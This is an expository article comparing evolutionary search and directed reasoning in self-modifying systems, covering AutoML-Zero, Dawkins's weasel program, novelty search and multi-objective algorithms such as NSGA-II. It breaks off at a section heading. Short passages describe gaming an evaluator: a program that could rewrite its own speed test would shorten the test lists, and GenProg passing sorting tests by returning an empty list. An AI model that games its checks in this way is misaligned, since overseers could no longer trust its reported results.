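# Random variation and directed reasoning as sources of improvement in self-modifying systems

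## How a system can change itself for the better

A self-modifying system changes its own parameters, its own code, or the procedure it uses to make such changes. Computer scientists have discussed such systems since at least the 1960s. In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines than any human could, and predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

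Every self-modifying system needs a source of candidate changes and a way to tell the good ones from the bad. Evolutionary search generates candidates with little or no foresight and uses tests to choose among them. A reasoning system uses a model of itself to work out which change should help. Most systems built in 2025 and 2026 combine the two methods.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection, but their underlying algorithm stays the same, so Yampolskiy counts this as self-modification only. Self-improvement makes the software perform better. Recursive self-improvement also makes it better at improving itself, and Yampolskiy knew of no working example when he wrote. He illustrates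 the difference between the last two with a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own source code. The first pass might yield a gain of 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more the gain reaches zero. The program is then faster but still applies only the rules it started with.

### What a system can change

For example, a program that keeps a shop's orders sorted by date might be allowed to edit its own sorting routine to make it faster. For lists shorter than 16 items, the routine uses insertion sort, which slides each item back to its place among the items before it. For longer lists, it uses merge sort, which sorts two halves and then merges them in order.

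A sorting program can raise a parameter from 16 to 24 without changing its code. It can also change the code, for example by replacing merge sort with another algorithm, or change the procedure that proposes edits. Suppose this procedure alters one line at random, and the program rewrites it to target the lines where the processor spends most of its time. This doesn't immediately make sorting faster, but it makes later edits more likely to help.

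Most current self-modifying systems use a language model to make their changes. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Developers train it on large bodies of text to predict how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

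A setting called the sampling temperature controls how widely these draws spread. At temperature T, the probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose only two tokens are possible, "merge" with a score of 2 and "insertion" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, "merge" has a probability of 0.88. This falls to 0.73 at a temperature of 2 and rises to 0.98 at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the highest-scoring token approaches 1.

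A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to read files, edit them and run programs until it reaches some stopping condition. The loop is essential to the usual definition, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) does not count a model that runs only once as an agent. An agent can have few tools. The experiments in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) began with an agent that had two, one for shell commands and one for inspecting and modifying files.

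Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe a self-improving agent as a language model's parameters plus a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Retraining the parameters is slow and expensive, but its effects are stable and broad. Editing the scaffold is faster and easier to undo, and it can still change the agent's behaviour a great deal. A coding agent can therefore rewrite much of itself while its language model stays fixed.

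Systems differ most in how far they can edit the procedure that proposes changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) places FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that evolve computer programs, at the start of a progression because their rules for proposing and selecting programs stay largely fixed. Agents that edit their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are further along, although a fixed routine still writes its instructions for self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues removed that restriction by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes in one editable program. In their main experiments, however, the program could not change the evaluation or the rule for choosing which version to build on.

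The idea of editing the procedure is older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its own problem-solving rules as data that it could modify and try out. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a human user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules. EURISKO could change its own methods but couldn't reliably test the changes by itself.

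### Proposing, testing and keeping

Any improvement step consists of proposing a change, testing it, and deciding what to keep. Generate-and-test is improvement by producing candidates and keeping those that pass a test. The phrase comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote of trial and error-elimination, and the psychologist Donald Campbell of blind variation and selective retention. *The trial-and-error method*, an entry in the online systems theory reference Principia Cybernetica Web, treats all three as names for one mechanism. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, argue that explanations of this form apply far outside biology, wherever one thing has come to fit another.

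A variation operator is a rule for making a new candidate from existing ones. The standard examples are mutation, which alters one candidate, and recombination, which joins pieces of two. An evaluator, called a fitness function in evolutionary computation, is the procedure that scores a candidate. An archive stores earlier candidates, including some that are not the best, and the system can make new candidates from them. Black-box search uses no information about a problem except the scores of the candidates it tries.

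An evolutionary version of the sorting program might make 50 copies of its routine, each with one random edit. It runs every copy on 1,000 stored lists of orders, discards any copy that sorts a list incorrectly, and keeps the ten fastest as parents for the next round. This process does not represent why one copy is faster than another.

A version of the program that reasons could start from the fact that the shop's orders arrive almost in sequence. Insertion sort needs at most about one comparison per item plus one for each pair of items in the wrong order. For 1,000 orders with 500 such pairs, that comes to about 1,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs 5,000 or more. The program therefore switches to insertion sort for long lists too. This is a reasoned modification, a change that a system chooses because a model or proof of its effects indicates that it will help. The program still proposes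 a change, tests it and keeps it, but it tests one candidate by calculation instead of timing fifty.

Testing fails if a system can carelessly edit its own evaluator. A sorting program that could rewrite its own speed test would score best by shortening the test lists. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator from systems that also change the criteria for improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey concern systems with a fixed evaluator.

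The rule for keeping candidates also matters, because the version that performs best now may not produce the best descendants. Zhang and colleagues add every version they evaluate to an archive. A version's chance of becoming a parent rises with its performance and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. The search therefore sometimes builds on versions that would have been discarded under a rule of keeping only the best performer.

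### Three contrasts

A method for improving a system can be random or deterministic, blind or informed, and dependent on tests or capable of proof. These three contrasts are separate, and real methods combine them in almost every way, though people often speak as if evolution always had the first property in each pair and reasoning the second.

Variation is random if its outcome depends on a random or pseudorandom draw. Pseudorandom numbers look random but are generated by a fixed formula. The opposite, deterministic variation, produces the same candidates in the same order on every run.

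Blind variation is variation that a system produces without knowledge of which candidates are more likely to succeed. Its opposite, informed variation, uses prior knowledge to produce promising candidates more often.

Systematic enumeration is blind but not random. If the sorting program tries every switching point from 1 to 1,000 in order, it uses neither chance nor knowledge of which values are promising. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* calls even deterministic systems "blind" if they are too complex for anyone to predict where they will end up.

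Suggestions sampled from a language model are random but informed. Two requests for a faster routine may produce different answers, but each is far more likely to be working code than a string of random characters would be. *DARWIN* (2026) explains that such models can serve as mutation and recombination operators because their training data implicitly contain rich prior knowledge, so the variations they produce make sense as code.

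Methods also differ in where their information comes from. Independent sampling draws candidates from a language model one by one without showing it earlier results, so the candidates reflect what the model learned in training but not how its previous suggestions performed. Black-box search starts with no prior knowledge and makes full use of the scores. Its individual mutations may be blind, but they start from candidates selected by earlier tests, so the search as a whole accumulates information.

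The psychologist Simonton (2022) concedes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that his earlier work equated blind variation with random variation, although Campbell never required blind variations to be random. Simonton now treats blindness as a matter of degree. He defines the "sightedness" of an idea as s = p × u × v, where p is the initial probability that the person produces the idea, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand. Each factor runs from 0 to 1.

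In the sorting program, a fully useful edit (u = 1) with an initial probability of 0.5 and prior knowledge (v) of 0.8 has a sightedness of 0.4. The same edit found by plain enumeration has a sightedness of zero, because v is zero. A confident proposal that turns out to be useless also has a sightedness of zero. Sightedness measures successful foresight in a single case, whereas "informed" describes the distribution from which a method draws all its candidates, including the failures.

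The remaining contrast is between keeping a change because it passed tests and keeping it because of a proof. Tests show only how a candidate performed on the cases someone ran, while a proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions. If the shop's stored lists are all nearly in sequence, insertion sort will pass every speed test, but the tests won't show that 1,000 orders in reverse sequence would take about half a million comparisons. A proof that states its assumption, that at most 500 pairs are out of order, makes it clear that the reversed list isn't covered. But a proof about comparisons doesn't account for the time the machine spends moving data in memory, which a stopwatch does record. Chen and colleagues make a related distinction, calling an evaluator a verifier if it comes with a guarantee that what it accepts is correct, and a judge if it doesn't.

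Yampolskiy distinguishes two ways a system might discover improvements to itself. It could search all possible programs up to some length and select one that it can prove is better. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that adopts only changes it has proved beneficial, belongs to this family. Alternatively, a system with some scientific competence could engineer a replacement and then test it. Proof is usually associated with informed proposals and testing with blind ones, but these two methods reverse that pairing. Yampolskiy considers the exhaustive search infeasible in practice.

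A system can also keep changes based on an argument that falls short of proof. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) describes a coding agent named ELITE that does this. In each round, ELITE writes seven modified versions of itself from the same parent, compares the mechanisms in their code, and writes one descendant that combines the compatible ones. It chooses what to combine without first testing any version on benchmark tasks. The average success rate on three sets of programming tasks rose from 62.7% to 76.1% over three runs.

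ELITE did keep some automatic checks that the code compiled and that basic functions such as tool calls worked. When the researchers removed these checks, the average was 52.0%, well below the starting agent's. In this setting, inspecting the code was enough to find useful changes but did not reliably keep out broken ones.

### The positions and the questions between them

Defenders of evolutionary search argue that nobody can predict which changes will improve a complicated system, so the reliable approach is to generate many varied candidates and test them. They value archives of past versions because a version that performs poorly today may later lead to the best one.

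Defenders of directed reasoning argue that most possible edits to a system are harmful or have no effect, and that a system with a good model of its own workings can skip them. They also argue that analysis can cover cases that no finite set of tests will reach.

Defenders of combining random variation with directed reasoning hold that a system should use learned knowledge to generate changes and tests to select which ones to keep. A language model is likely to produce sensible edits, and measuring their results reveals many of its mistakes.

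These positions part on four questions:

- How many trials does knowledge save? The shop's program might need ten edits to reach a given speed, or ten thousand.
- Does search need randomness, or would an orderly sweep through the possible edits do as well?
- Does innovation need blind variation, or can a system reach a new kind of sorting algorithm from what it already knows?
- Which method produces the fastest routine when all of them get the same budget of computation and tests?

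## The case for evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm can improve something that nobody understands, as long as there is a way to score it.

### The evolutionary loop

The algorithm begins with a population of candidates, which can be random, copies of an existing design, or even empty programs. The evaluator scores each one.

The algorithm then chooses parents, often by tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. In a population of 100 with tournaments of ten, the top candidate wins one tournament in ten, and the candidate ranked tenth wins about one in 25. The candidate ranked 50th wins only about one in 7,000, because all nine of its rivals would have to come from the bottom half. With tournaments of two, the same candidate wins about one in 100. Larger tournaments therefore concentrate the search more on the current leaders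 and preserve less variety. A search with several goals can use Pareto selection, which favours candidates that no rival beats on one goal without doing worse on another.

The parents then produce children. In the shop's sorting program, a random mutation might delete a line or change the list length at which the program switches to merge sort. If one parent has a better switching point and the other skips lists that are already in order, recombination may give a child both improvements.

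According to the building-block hypothesis, evolutionary algorithms succeed largely by combining short, successful parts into larger successful ones. Researchers disagree about whether this applies to evolving programs, where a line of code may be useful only alongside the lines around it. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) describes how O'Reilly and Oppacher questioned whether such programs contain building blocks at all.

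In the last step, replacement, the children take the places of existing candidates. Some algorithms discard the worst candidates and others the oldest. The cycle then repeats until a candidate is good enough or the budget runs out.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) argues that evolution can happen in any medium that combines replication, variation and selection. On a computer, the algorithm needs a way to copy, alter and evaluate candidates. It doesn't need a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves the score fastest. Developers train neural networks by following gradients, but a gradient exists only where small changes have small effects. In code, by contrast, deleting one line may break a program completely or make no difference.

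The algorithm also needs no model that predicts what an edit will do, and no explanation of why an edit worked.

### The weasel program

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a small program to show how much selection can achieve when its effects accumulate. The program searches for a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, each of which could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ (about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰) possible strings. A computer that had tried ten million random strings per second since the universe began would have tried fewer than 10²⁵.

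Dawkins's program starts with a random string and makes many copies of it, with occasional errors. It then picks the copy that most resembles the target and copies that one. In one run, the string was still gibberish after ten generations. After 30 generations it was "METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL", and after 43 it matched the target.

A simplified version shows why so few generations are enough. Each generation consists of 100 copies of the parent string, each with one randomly chosen character changed to a different symbol. The best copy replaces the parent if it has more correct characters. When w characters are wrong, a copy improves on the parent with probability w/728, because the chance of changing a wrong character is w/28 and the chance of changing it to the right symbol is 1/26. A random string has about 27 wrong characters, and 98% of generations starting from there produce an improvement.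 With one wrong character left, only 13% do, so the last correction takes about eight generations on average. The whole search takes about 46 generations, or 4,600 strings. Mathematicians can prove run-time bounds for simple searches of this kind.

One objection is that the program already contains the answer. Its evaluator compares every string with the target, so the search can't discover anything the programmer didn't know. Dawkins acknowledged that the example is misleading in this respect, because natural selection has no distant target and favours only what helps organisms survive and reproduce now.

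The evaluator also gives credit for each correct character. If it rewarded only a perfect match, every other string would score zero, selection couldn't favor one over another, and the program would need about as many attempts as random guessing. The weasel program therefore shows that cumulative selection is vastly faster than guessing when partial solutions score better than useless ones. It can't show that real problems reward partial solutions this way.

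### AutoML-Zero

In a more demanding test, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, 2020) evolved complete machine-learning algorithms. Its evaluator contained no target program and measured only how accurately each candidate performed after learning from examples.

Each candidate program had three parts. Setup prepared the program's memory, Predict produced an answer for an example, and Learn adjusted the memory once the correct answer was available. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations people typically learn by the end of high school. The list didn't include derivatives, so a program could follow a gradient only if the search evolved a way to calculate one.

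In each cycle, the algorithm drew ten candidates at random, copied the best one, usually mutated the copy, and removed the oldest candidate in the population. A mutation could insert or remove an instruction, randomise all the instructions in one of the three parts, or change one of an instruction's arguments. The team also tried a preliminary form of recombination, which didn't help.

Real and colleagues first compared this method with random search on linear regression, the task of fitting a weighted sum of inputs to an output. Only about one random program in ten million beat a hand-designed solution. With the same total number of evaluations, evolution succeeded five times as often, even though the researchers counted at most one success per evolutionary run. The gap widened on harder tasks, and random search found no solutions on nonlinear data. They attribute the advantage to intermediate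 discoveries, which evolutionary search can keep and build on, whereas random search starts again with every program.

The researchers used human knowledge to narrow the search in these comparisons, allowing only the operations that a known solution requires and fixing the length of each part. They also generated data with small neural networks and searched, under similar restrictions, for programs that could reproduce it. When the evaluator used a single task, the winning program simply contained the right numbers for that task. When it used many tasks (up to 100) with different numbers, the search produced a neural network that learned by backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each parameter contributed to an error.

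The main experiment removed most of these restrictions. It began with empty programs and ran on 10,000 processor cores. The task was to distinguish two kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program outperformed a hand-designed two-layer neural network on pairs of objects that the search had not used.

In the final test, the best evolved program was 84.06% accurate, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression, a simpler linear method. The researchers had tuned both alternatives with as much computation as they had spent discovering and tuning the evolved program. The evolved program used several techniques that human researchers had also invented. For instance, it made predictions with the sum of its parameters from every training step, and removing this feature lowered its accuracy by 4.11 percentage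 points.

In further experiments that began with a working neural network, the search adapted its programs to the conditions of the test. When the programs had only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way to add random noise inside the network, which can stop a program from merely memorising its examples. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples did this. When training was short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer.

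AutoML-Zero showed that useful learning algorithms can evolve from scratch, but the two-layer network they were compared with was a weak baseline even in 2020. The search's 65 operations couldn't express convolution, which the best image-recognition systems relied on. People also had to do a lot of work on the evolved programs. Some programs calculated an important setting from a quantity that happened to have the right value on the search tasks. These could fail on new data until a researcher found the calculation and replaced it with an adjustable number.

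### Designs that nobody planned

If the evaluator contains no target, the search may find a solution its designers never considered. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such cases from the researchers who encountered them.

To help a six-legged robot keep walking after an injury, one team used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites to build a large collection of gaits in simulation. The algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. The team assumed the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

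Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly. When Thompson disabled the parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit, performance got worse. The circuit apparently depended on subtle electromagnetic effects between components that weren't wired together. An engineer working from a standard model of the chip, which leaves these effects out, would probably never have used them. However, the circuit also depended on the laboratory's temperature and on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

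Some unforeseen designs are useless. Researchers ran GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolution, on a faulty sorting routine. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the routine so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often evolution produces something both new and useful. The cases do show that a search without foresight can find working designs that experts had thought impossible. Such a search is also not constrained by what its designers meant, which makes errors in the evaluator more dangerous.

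### When the objective misleads

An evaluator can also measure progress towards the right goal and still mislead the search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this problem deception and illustrate it with a Chinese finger trap. A person whose fingers are stuck must first push them together, which looks like a step backwards. An evaluator that rewarded the distance between the fingers would never favour that move.

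Kenneth Stanley came to this view through Picbreeder, a website where users evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* recounts how he was breeding variations of an alien face when its eyes moved lower and began to look like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car. A later test used an algorithm to evolve images that people had already found on Picbreeder, including a skull, by rewarding resemblance to the target. Stanley reported terrible results after 30,000 generations. The ancestors of the skull image had not looked like skulls, so the algorithm would have discarded them.

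Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores the goal entirely. The researcher first decides how to describe behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries. A candidate whose novelty exceeds a set threshold enters the archive. Because the archive records where the search has been, old behaviours stop earning rewards and the population keeps spreading out.

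Lehman and Stanley tested this method on simulated robots in mazes. An evolving neural network controlled each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal. Conventional selection rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, novelty search rewarded them for finishing far from where others had finished, and a third version assigned scores at random. All three versions used the same evolutionary algorithm and settings.

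The mazes contained dead ends that came close to the goal. In the hard maze, a robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that solved each maze.

| Maze | Novelty search | Selection for closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

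Even in the medium maze, selection for closeness needed about 56,000 evaluations on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. In the hard maze, it did no better than random selection. Most of its robots ended up in dead ends, whereas those from novelty search were spread throughout the maze.

Novelty search works best when the environment limits the number of trivial ways to be different. In the version of the maze with two walls removed, robots could leave and wander across an unlimited empty area, where every new stopping place counted as novel, so they could earn rewards without learning anything about the maze.

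The method also depends on a good description of behaviour. Recording where each robot stopped suited the task, which was to reach a particular place. When the researchers described each robot only by its closeness to the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in very different places could have the same description. Novelty search has no fixed objective, but a person must still decide which differences in behaviour matter.

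Other methods use an archive as a set of starting points. Quanta Magazine describes how Go-Explore, developed by Stanley, Lehman and three colleagues at Uber, plays the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Whenever the character reaches a new combination of location and possessions, the program stores it with the actions that led there. It then picks a stored state, explores at random from that point, and saves anything new. If it finds a faster way to reach a stored state, it replaces the old route. Go-Explore beat both the best existing algorithms and the human world record. The archive in Zhang and colleagues' self-modifying agents has a similar purpose.

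Defenders call such intermediate results stepping stones. Keeping many of them means spending effort on paths that lead nowhere. A search for whatever is new may also take a long time to solve a particular problem.

### Does the search stall as programs grow?

Critics of evolutionary search point out that most of its successes involve small programs. The number of possible programs multiplies with every added instruction, and working programs become a shrinking fraction of the total. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) supposes that the number of working programs grows only as the square root of the number of possible ones. On that assumption, one in a million programs would work in a space of 10¹² programs, but only one in 10¹² would work in a space of 10²⁴. The paper concludes that genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, is hopeless for some programs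 that are quite small by ordinary standards, but that it can outperform people on small problems that nobody has yet solved.

Evolving programs also tend to fill up with code that has no effect, a problem called bloat. *Going back to our roots* describes this growth as nearly unlimited unless researchers restrain it, and says useful applications are limited to about 50 to 250 lines of code.

*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) followed populations for tens of thousands of generations. Every program in a population could have the same score for tens or even hundreds of generations at a time, so selection had no effect. The programs contained huge sections of useless code, sometimes with hundreds of thousands of instructions. These sections absorbed most of the changes from recombination, so the working code at the core hardly ever changed. This protected the population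 from harmful changes but also blocked useful ones. Without selection, program size drifted both up and down, which suggests that bloat eventually limits itself.

More recent systems can stall as well, even when a language model proposes the changes. *EVIL* (2026) describes a search for programs that make predictions about time series and event sequences. The researchers extended one run from 100 iterations to 800. The longer run set 21 new records on the validation data used to compare programs, and ended with a program of about 400 lines. But the improvements were tiny, and results on separate test data did not noticeably improve. The researchers suspect that their evaluator was partly responsible, because the validation set was small, the scores were noisy, and the benchmark may have been too easy to separate similar programs. If so, better mutations alone would not have helped much.

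Defenders reply that researchers can restrain bloat, the growth of useless code. In *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, Ratle and Sebag replaced the population of programs with probabilities for the grammatical rules that generate them. This kept bloat under control on a problem modelled on a real application. Real and colleagues took a simpler approach in AutoML-Zero, making mutations twice as likely to remove an instruction as to add one.

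They also argue that a search without visible progress may still be preparing for it. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* explores this idea with cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change according to a fixed rule. The experiment starts with a rule whose pattern dies out immediately and mutates one entry in the rule at a time. It keeps a mutation if the pattern lasts at least as long as before but still dies out eventually. Some runs reached patterns lasting 107, 162 and 723 steps. Across 100 runs, long periods without improvement usually ended in a sudden jump, often after a single mutation.

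Neutral mutations, which leave a pattern's lifetime unchanged, explain many of these jumps. In one case, the pattern used only 18 of the 26 entries in its rule. The other eight could each take any of three values, so 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules produced the same pattern. Mutations could accumulate harmlessly in the unused entries until another change brought those entries into use. Code that does nothing can be a burden, but it can also provide variation for later mutations to act on. Real and colleagues therefore kept programs that had different code but gave identical results, since a later mutation might affect them differently.

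Even in the cellular automata, which are far simpler than a useful program, mutation could not reach some patterns. The 524,288 symmetric rules of one type produced 77 distinct patterns that eventually died out. Two of these could not be reached from the starting rule by any sequence of acceptable mutations.

Another remedy is to restart the search or begin with a better program. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) evolved optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's parameters during training. The search started from AdamW, a widely used optimiser designed by people, instead of random programs. It stopped improving after about 300,000 programs, and restarting it from the best program so far led to further gains. Results varied so much between runs that the researchers also had to repeat the search several times from AdamW.

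Researchers can also give the search larger parts, so that a useful program needs fewer of them. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) presents LACE, which builds machine-learning programs from existing software libraries, whereas AutoML-Zero used basic mathematical operations. A language model writes the candidates, and most of them run. LACE produced working programs for all 68 tasks in its evaluation and was competitive with AutoGluon, an established automated machine-learning system. But the kinds of programs it writes depend on which components people provide and mention. In a test on five tasks, LACE never used TabPFN, an installed component, until the researchers named it in the prompt.

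## Searching for several goals at once

A program usually has to meet more than one goal. The shop's sorting routine should be fast, but it may also have to fit in the small memory of a handheld scanner, and edits that speed it up often make it larger. Evolutionary algorithms can search for good compromises before anyone has decided how much speed to give up to save a kilobyte.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

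One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Suppose the shop has four versions of its routine, and lower numbers are better:

| Version | Size (kilobytes) | Running time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 7 |

B dominates D because it is both smaller and faster. Of A, B and C, A is the smallest but slowest and C is the fastest but largest, so none of the three dominates another. The front therefore consists of A, B and C.

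Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, describe the traditional alternative, which is to combine the goals into one score and solve the problem again for each new combination. The commonest formula is a weighted sum. If size has weight w, between 0 and 1, and running time has weight 1 − w, the versions on the front score as follows:

- A: w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w
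- B: 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w
- C: 9w + (1 − w) = 1 + 8w

B beats A only if w is less than 3/7 (about 0.43), and it beats C only if w is more than 5/9 (about 0.56). No weight meets both conditions, so no weighted sum selects B, even though it is the only compromise. With equal weights, for example, A and C both score 5 and B scores 5.5. On a graph, B lies on the worse side of the straight line from A to C. Mathematicians call a front with such a dent non-convex.

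Other formulas can select B. If each version's score is the worse of its two numbers, B scores 6, while A and C score 9. Allmendinger and colleagues consider non-linear formulas like this one more useful than weighted sums when the front is non-convex.

### How NSGA-II finds a front

Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced NSGA-II, which became the most widely used evolutionary algorithm for problems with several goals. It starts with a random population of N candidates and repeats four steps:

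1. It makes N children by recombination and mutation, choosing the parents in tournaments of two.
2. It pools the parents and children, so a good parent can survive even if all the children are worse.
3. It sorts the pool into fronts. The first front contains every candidate that nothing in the pool dominates. The algorithm sets these aside, finds the candidates that nothing in the remainder dominates, and continues until it has sorted them all.
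4. It fills the next population one front at a time, starting with the first. If a front has more members than there are places left, it keeps the members with the largest crowding distance.

Crowding distance measures how isolated a candidate is within its front. For each goal, the algorithm sorts the front's members by score. It gives the members at the two ends an infinite distance. For every other member, it divides the gap between the two neighbours' scores by the gap between the highest and lowest scores. A member's crowding distance is the sum of these fractions over all goals.

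Suppose N is 3 and the pool contains two more versions of the sorting routine, E (2, 8) and F (8, 8). The first front is A, E, B and C, the second is D, and the third is F. The first front has one version too many. A and C stay because they are at the ends. E lies between A and B, so its distance is 4/8 + 3/8 = 0.875. B lies between E and C, so its distance is 7/8 + 7/8 = 1.75. The algorithm drops E because its distance is smaller, and keeps B, which no weighted sum would select.

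A population suits this task because the answer is a set of trade-offs, and a population can improve many of them in one run. A method that finds one solution at a time needs a separate run for each. On most of Deb and colleagues' test problems, NSGA-II came closer to the true Pareto front and covered it more evenly than two other evolutionary algorithms.

### Hypervolume

Comparing two such algorithms requires a score for a whole front. The usual measure is hypervolume, the volume of the region that the candidates dominate, bounded by a chosen reference point. With two goals, this volume is an area.

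Suppose the reference point for versions A, B and C is a size of 10 and a running time of 10. Between sizes 1 and 5, only A covers any area, a strip 4 wide and 1 high, which adds 4. Between sizes 5 and 9, B extends the height to 4, which adds 16. Between sizes 9 and 10, C extends it to 9, which adds 9. The total area is 29. Without B it would be 17, and adding D would leave it at 29, because B already covers everything that D does.

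A set of candidates that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey of the measure, notes that only indicators based on hypervolume have this property. Some algorithms therefore also use hypervolume for selection, replacing crowding distance with the hypervolume that each candidate adds.

The result depends on the reference point. At (10, 10), B adds 12 to the total, while A adds 4 and C adds 5. If the reference point moves to (20, 20), B still adds 12, but A adds 44 and C adds 55. At (9, 9), A and C add nothing. *R2 v2* (2024) warns that a distant reference point favours the ends of the front and a close one ignores candidates outside a limited region. According to *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), a common remedy is to place the point slightly beyond the worst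 score on the front for each goal.

### Why more goals make the search harder

Dominance becomes less useful for selection as the number of goals grows. Allmendinger and colleagues consider two random candidates whose scores on m goals are independent and never tie. The probability that either dominates the other is 1/2^(m−1), which is 1 in 2 for two goals and 1 in 512 for ten. The probability is higher when goals tend to improve together and lower when they conflict.

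Allmendinger and colleagues also generated random problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were on the Pareto front with two goals, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. At that point, selecting candidates because they are on the front is almost the same as selecting at random.

Selection then depends almost entirely on the rule for choosing within a front, and crowding distance is a poor rule for this. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, proved this for a simple test problem, OneMinMax. Each candidate is a string of zeros and ones. In the two-goal version, one goal is to maximize the number of ones and the other is to maximize the number of zeros. Every string is on the front, so the algorithm only has to collect a string for each possible pair of scores. NSGA-II does this efficiently, but in versions with three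 or more goals it needs exponential time to collect the whole front. Until then, it keeps missing a constant fraction of the front, even if the population is several times larger than the front.

Zheng and Doerr traced the failure to the way crowding distance treats each goal separately. In their example with four goals, where higher scores are better, four candidates score (99, 101, 0, 200), (101, 99, 0, 200), (0, 200, 99, 101) and (0, 200, 101, 99). A fifth scores (100, 100, 100, 100), far from all the others, but on each goal its 100 lies between a 99 and a 101. Its crowding distance is about 0.08, the lowest of the five, so NSGA-II would discard it first. This can't happen with two goals, because sorting a front by one goal also sorts it by the other, in reverse. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) proves a similar failure on another test problem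 with four or more goals.

Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024) fix this in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* by measuring how far apart candidates are on all goals together. With this change, NSGA-II finds the whole front of OneMinMax and three other test problems in polynomial time for any fixed number of goals. Its successor, NSGA-III, also works, using reference points that, according to *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026), keep the candidates well spread. Selection by hypervolume works too, but *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) cites a proof that the time needed to calculate hypervolume exactly grows faster than any polynomial in the number of goals, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

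No selection rule can make the front smaller. For OneMinMax strings of 400 symbols, the front has 401 points with two goals, 40,401 with four, and about 104 million with eight. Even an algorithm that found every point would leave a designer with far too many to compare.

### One utility function

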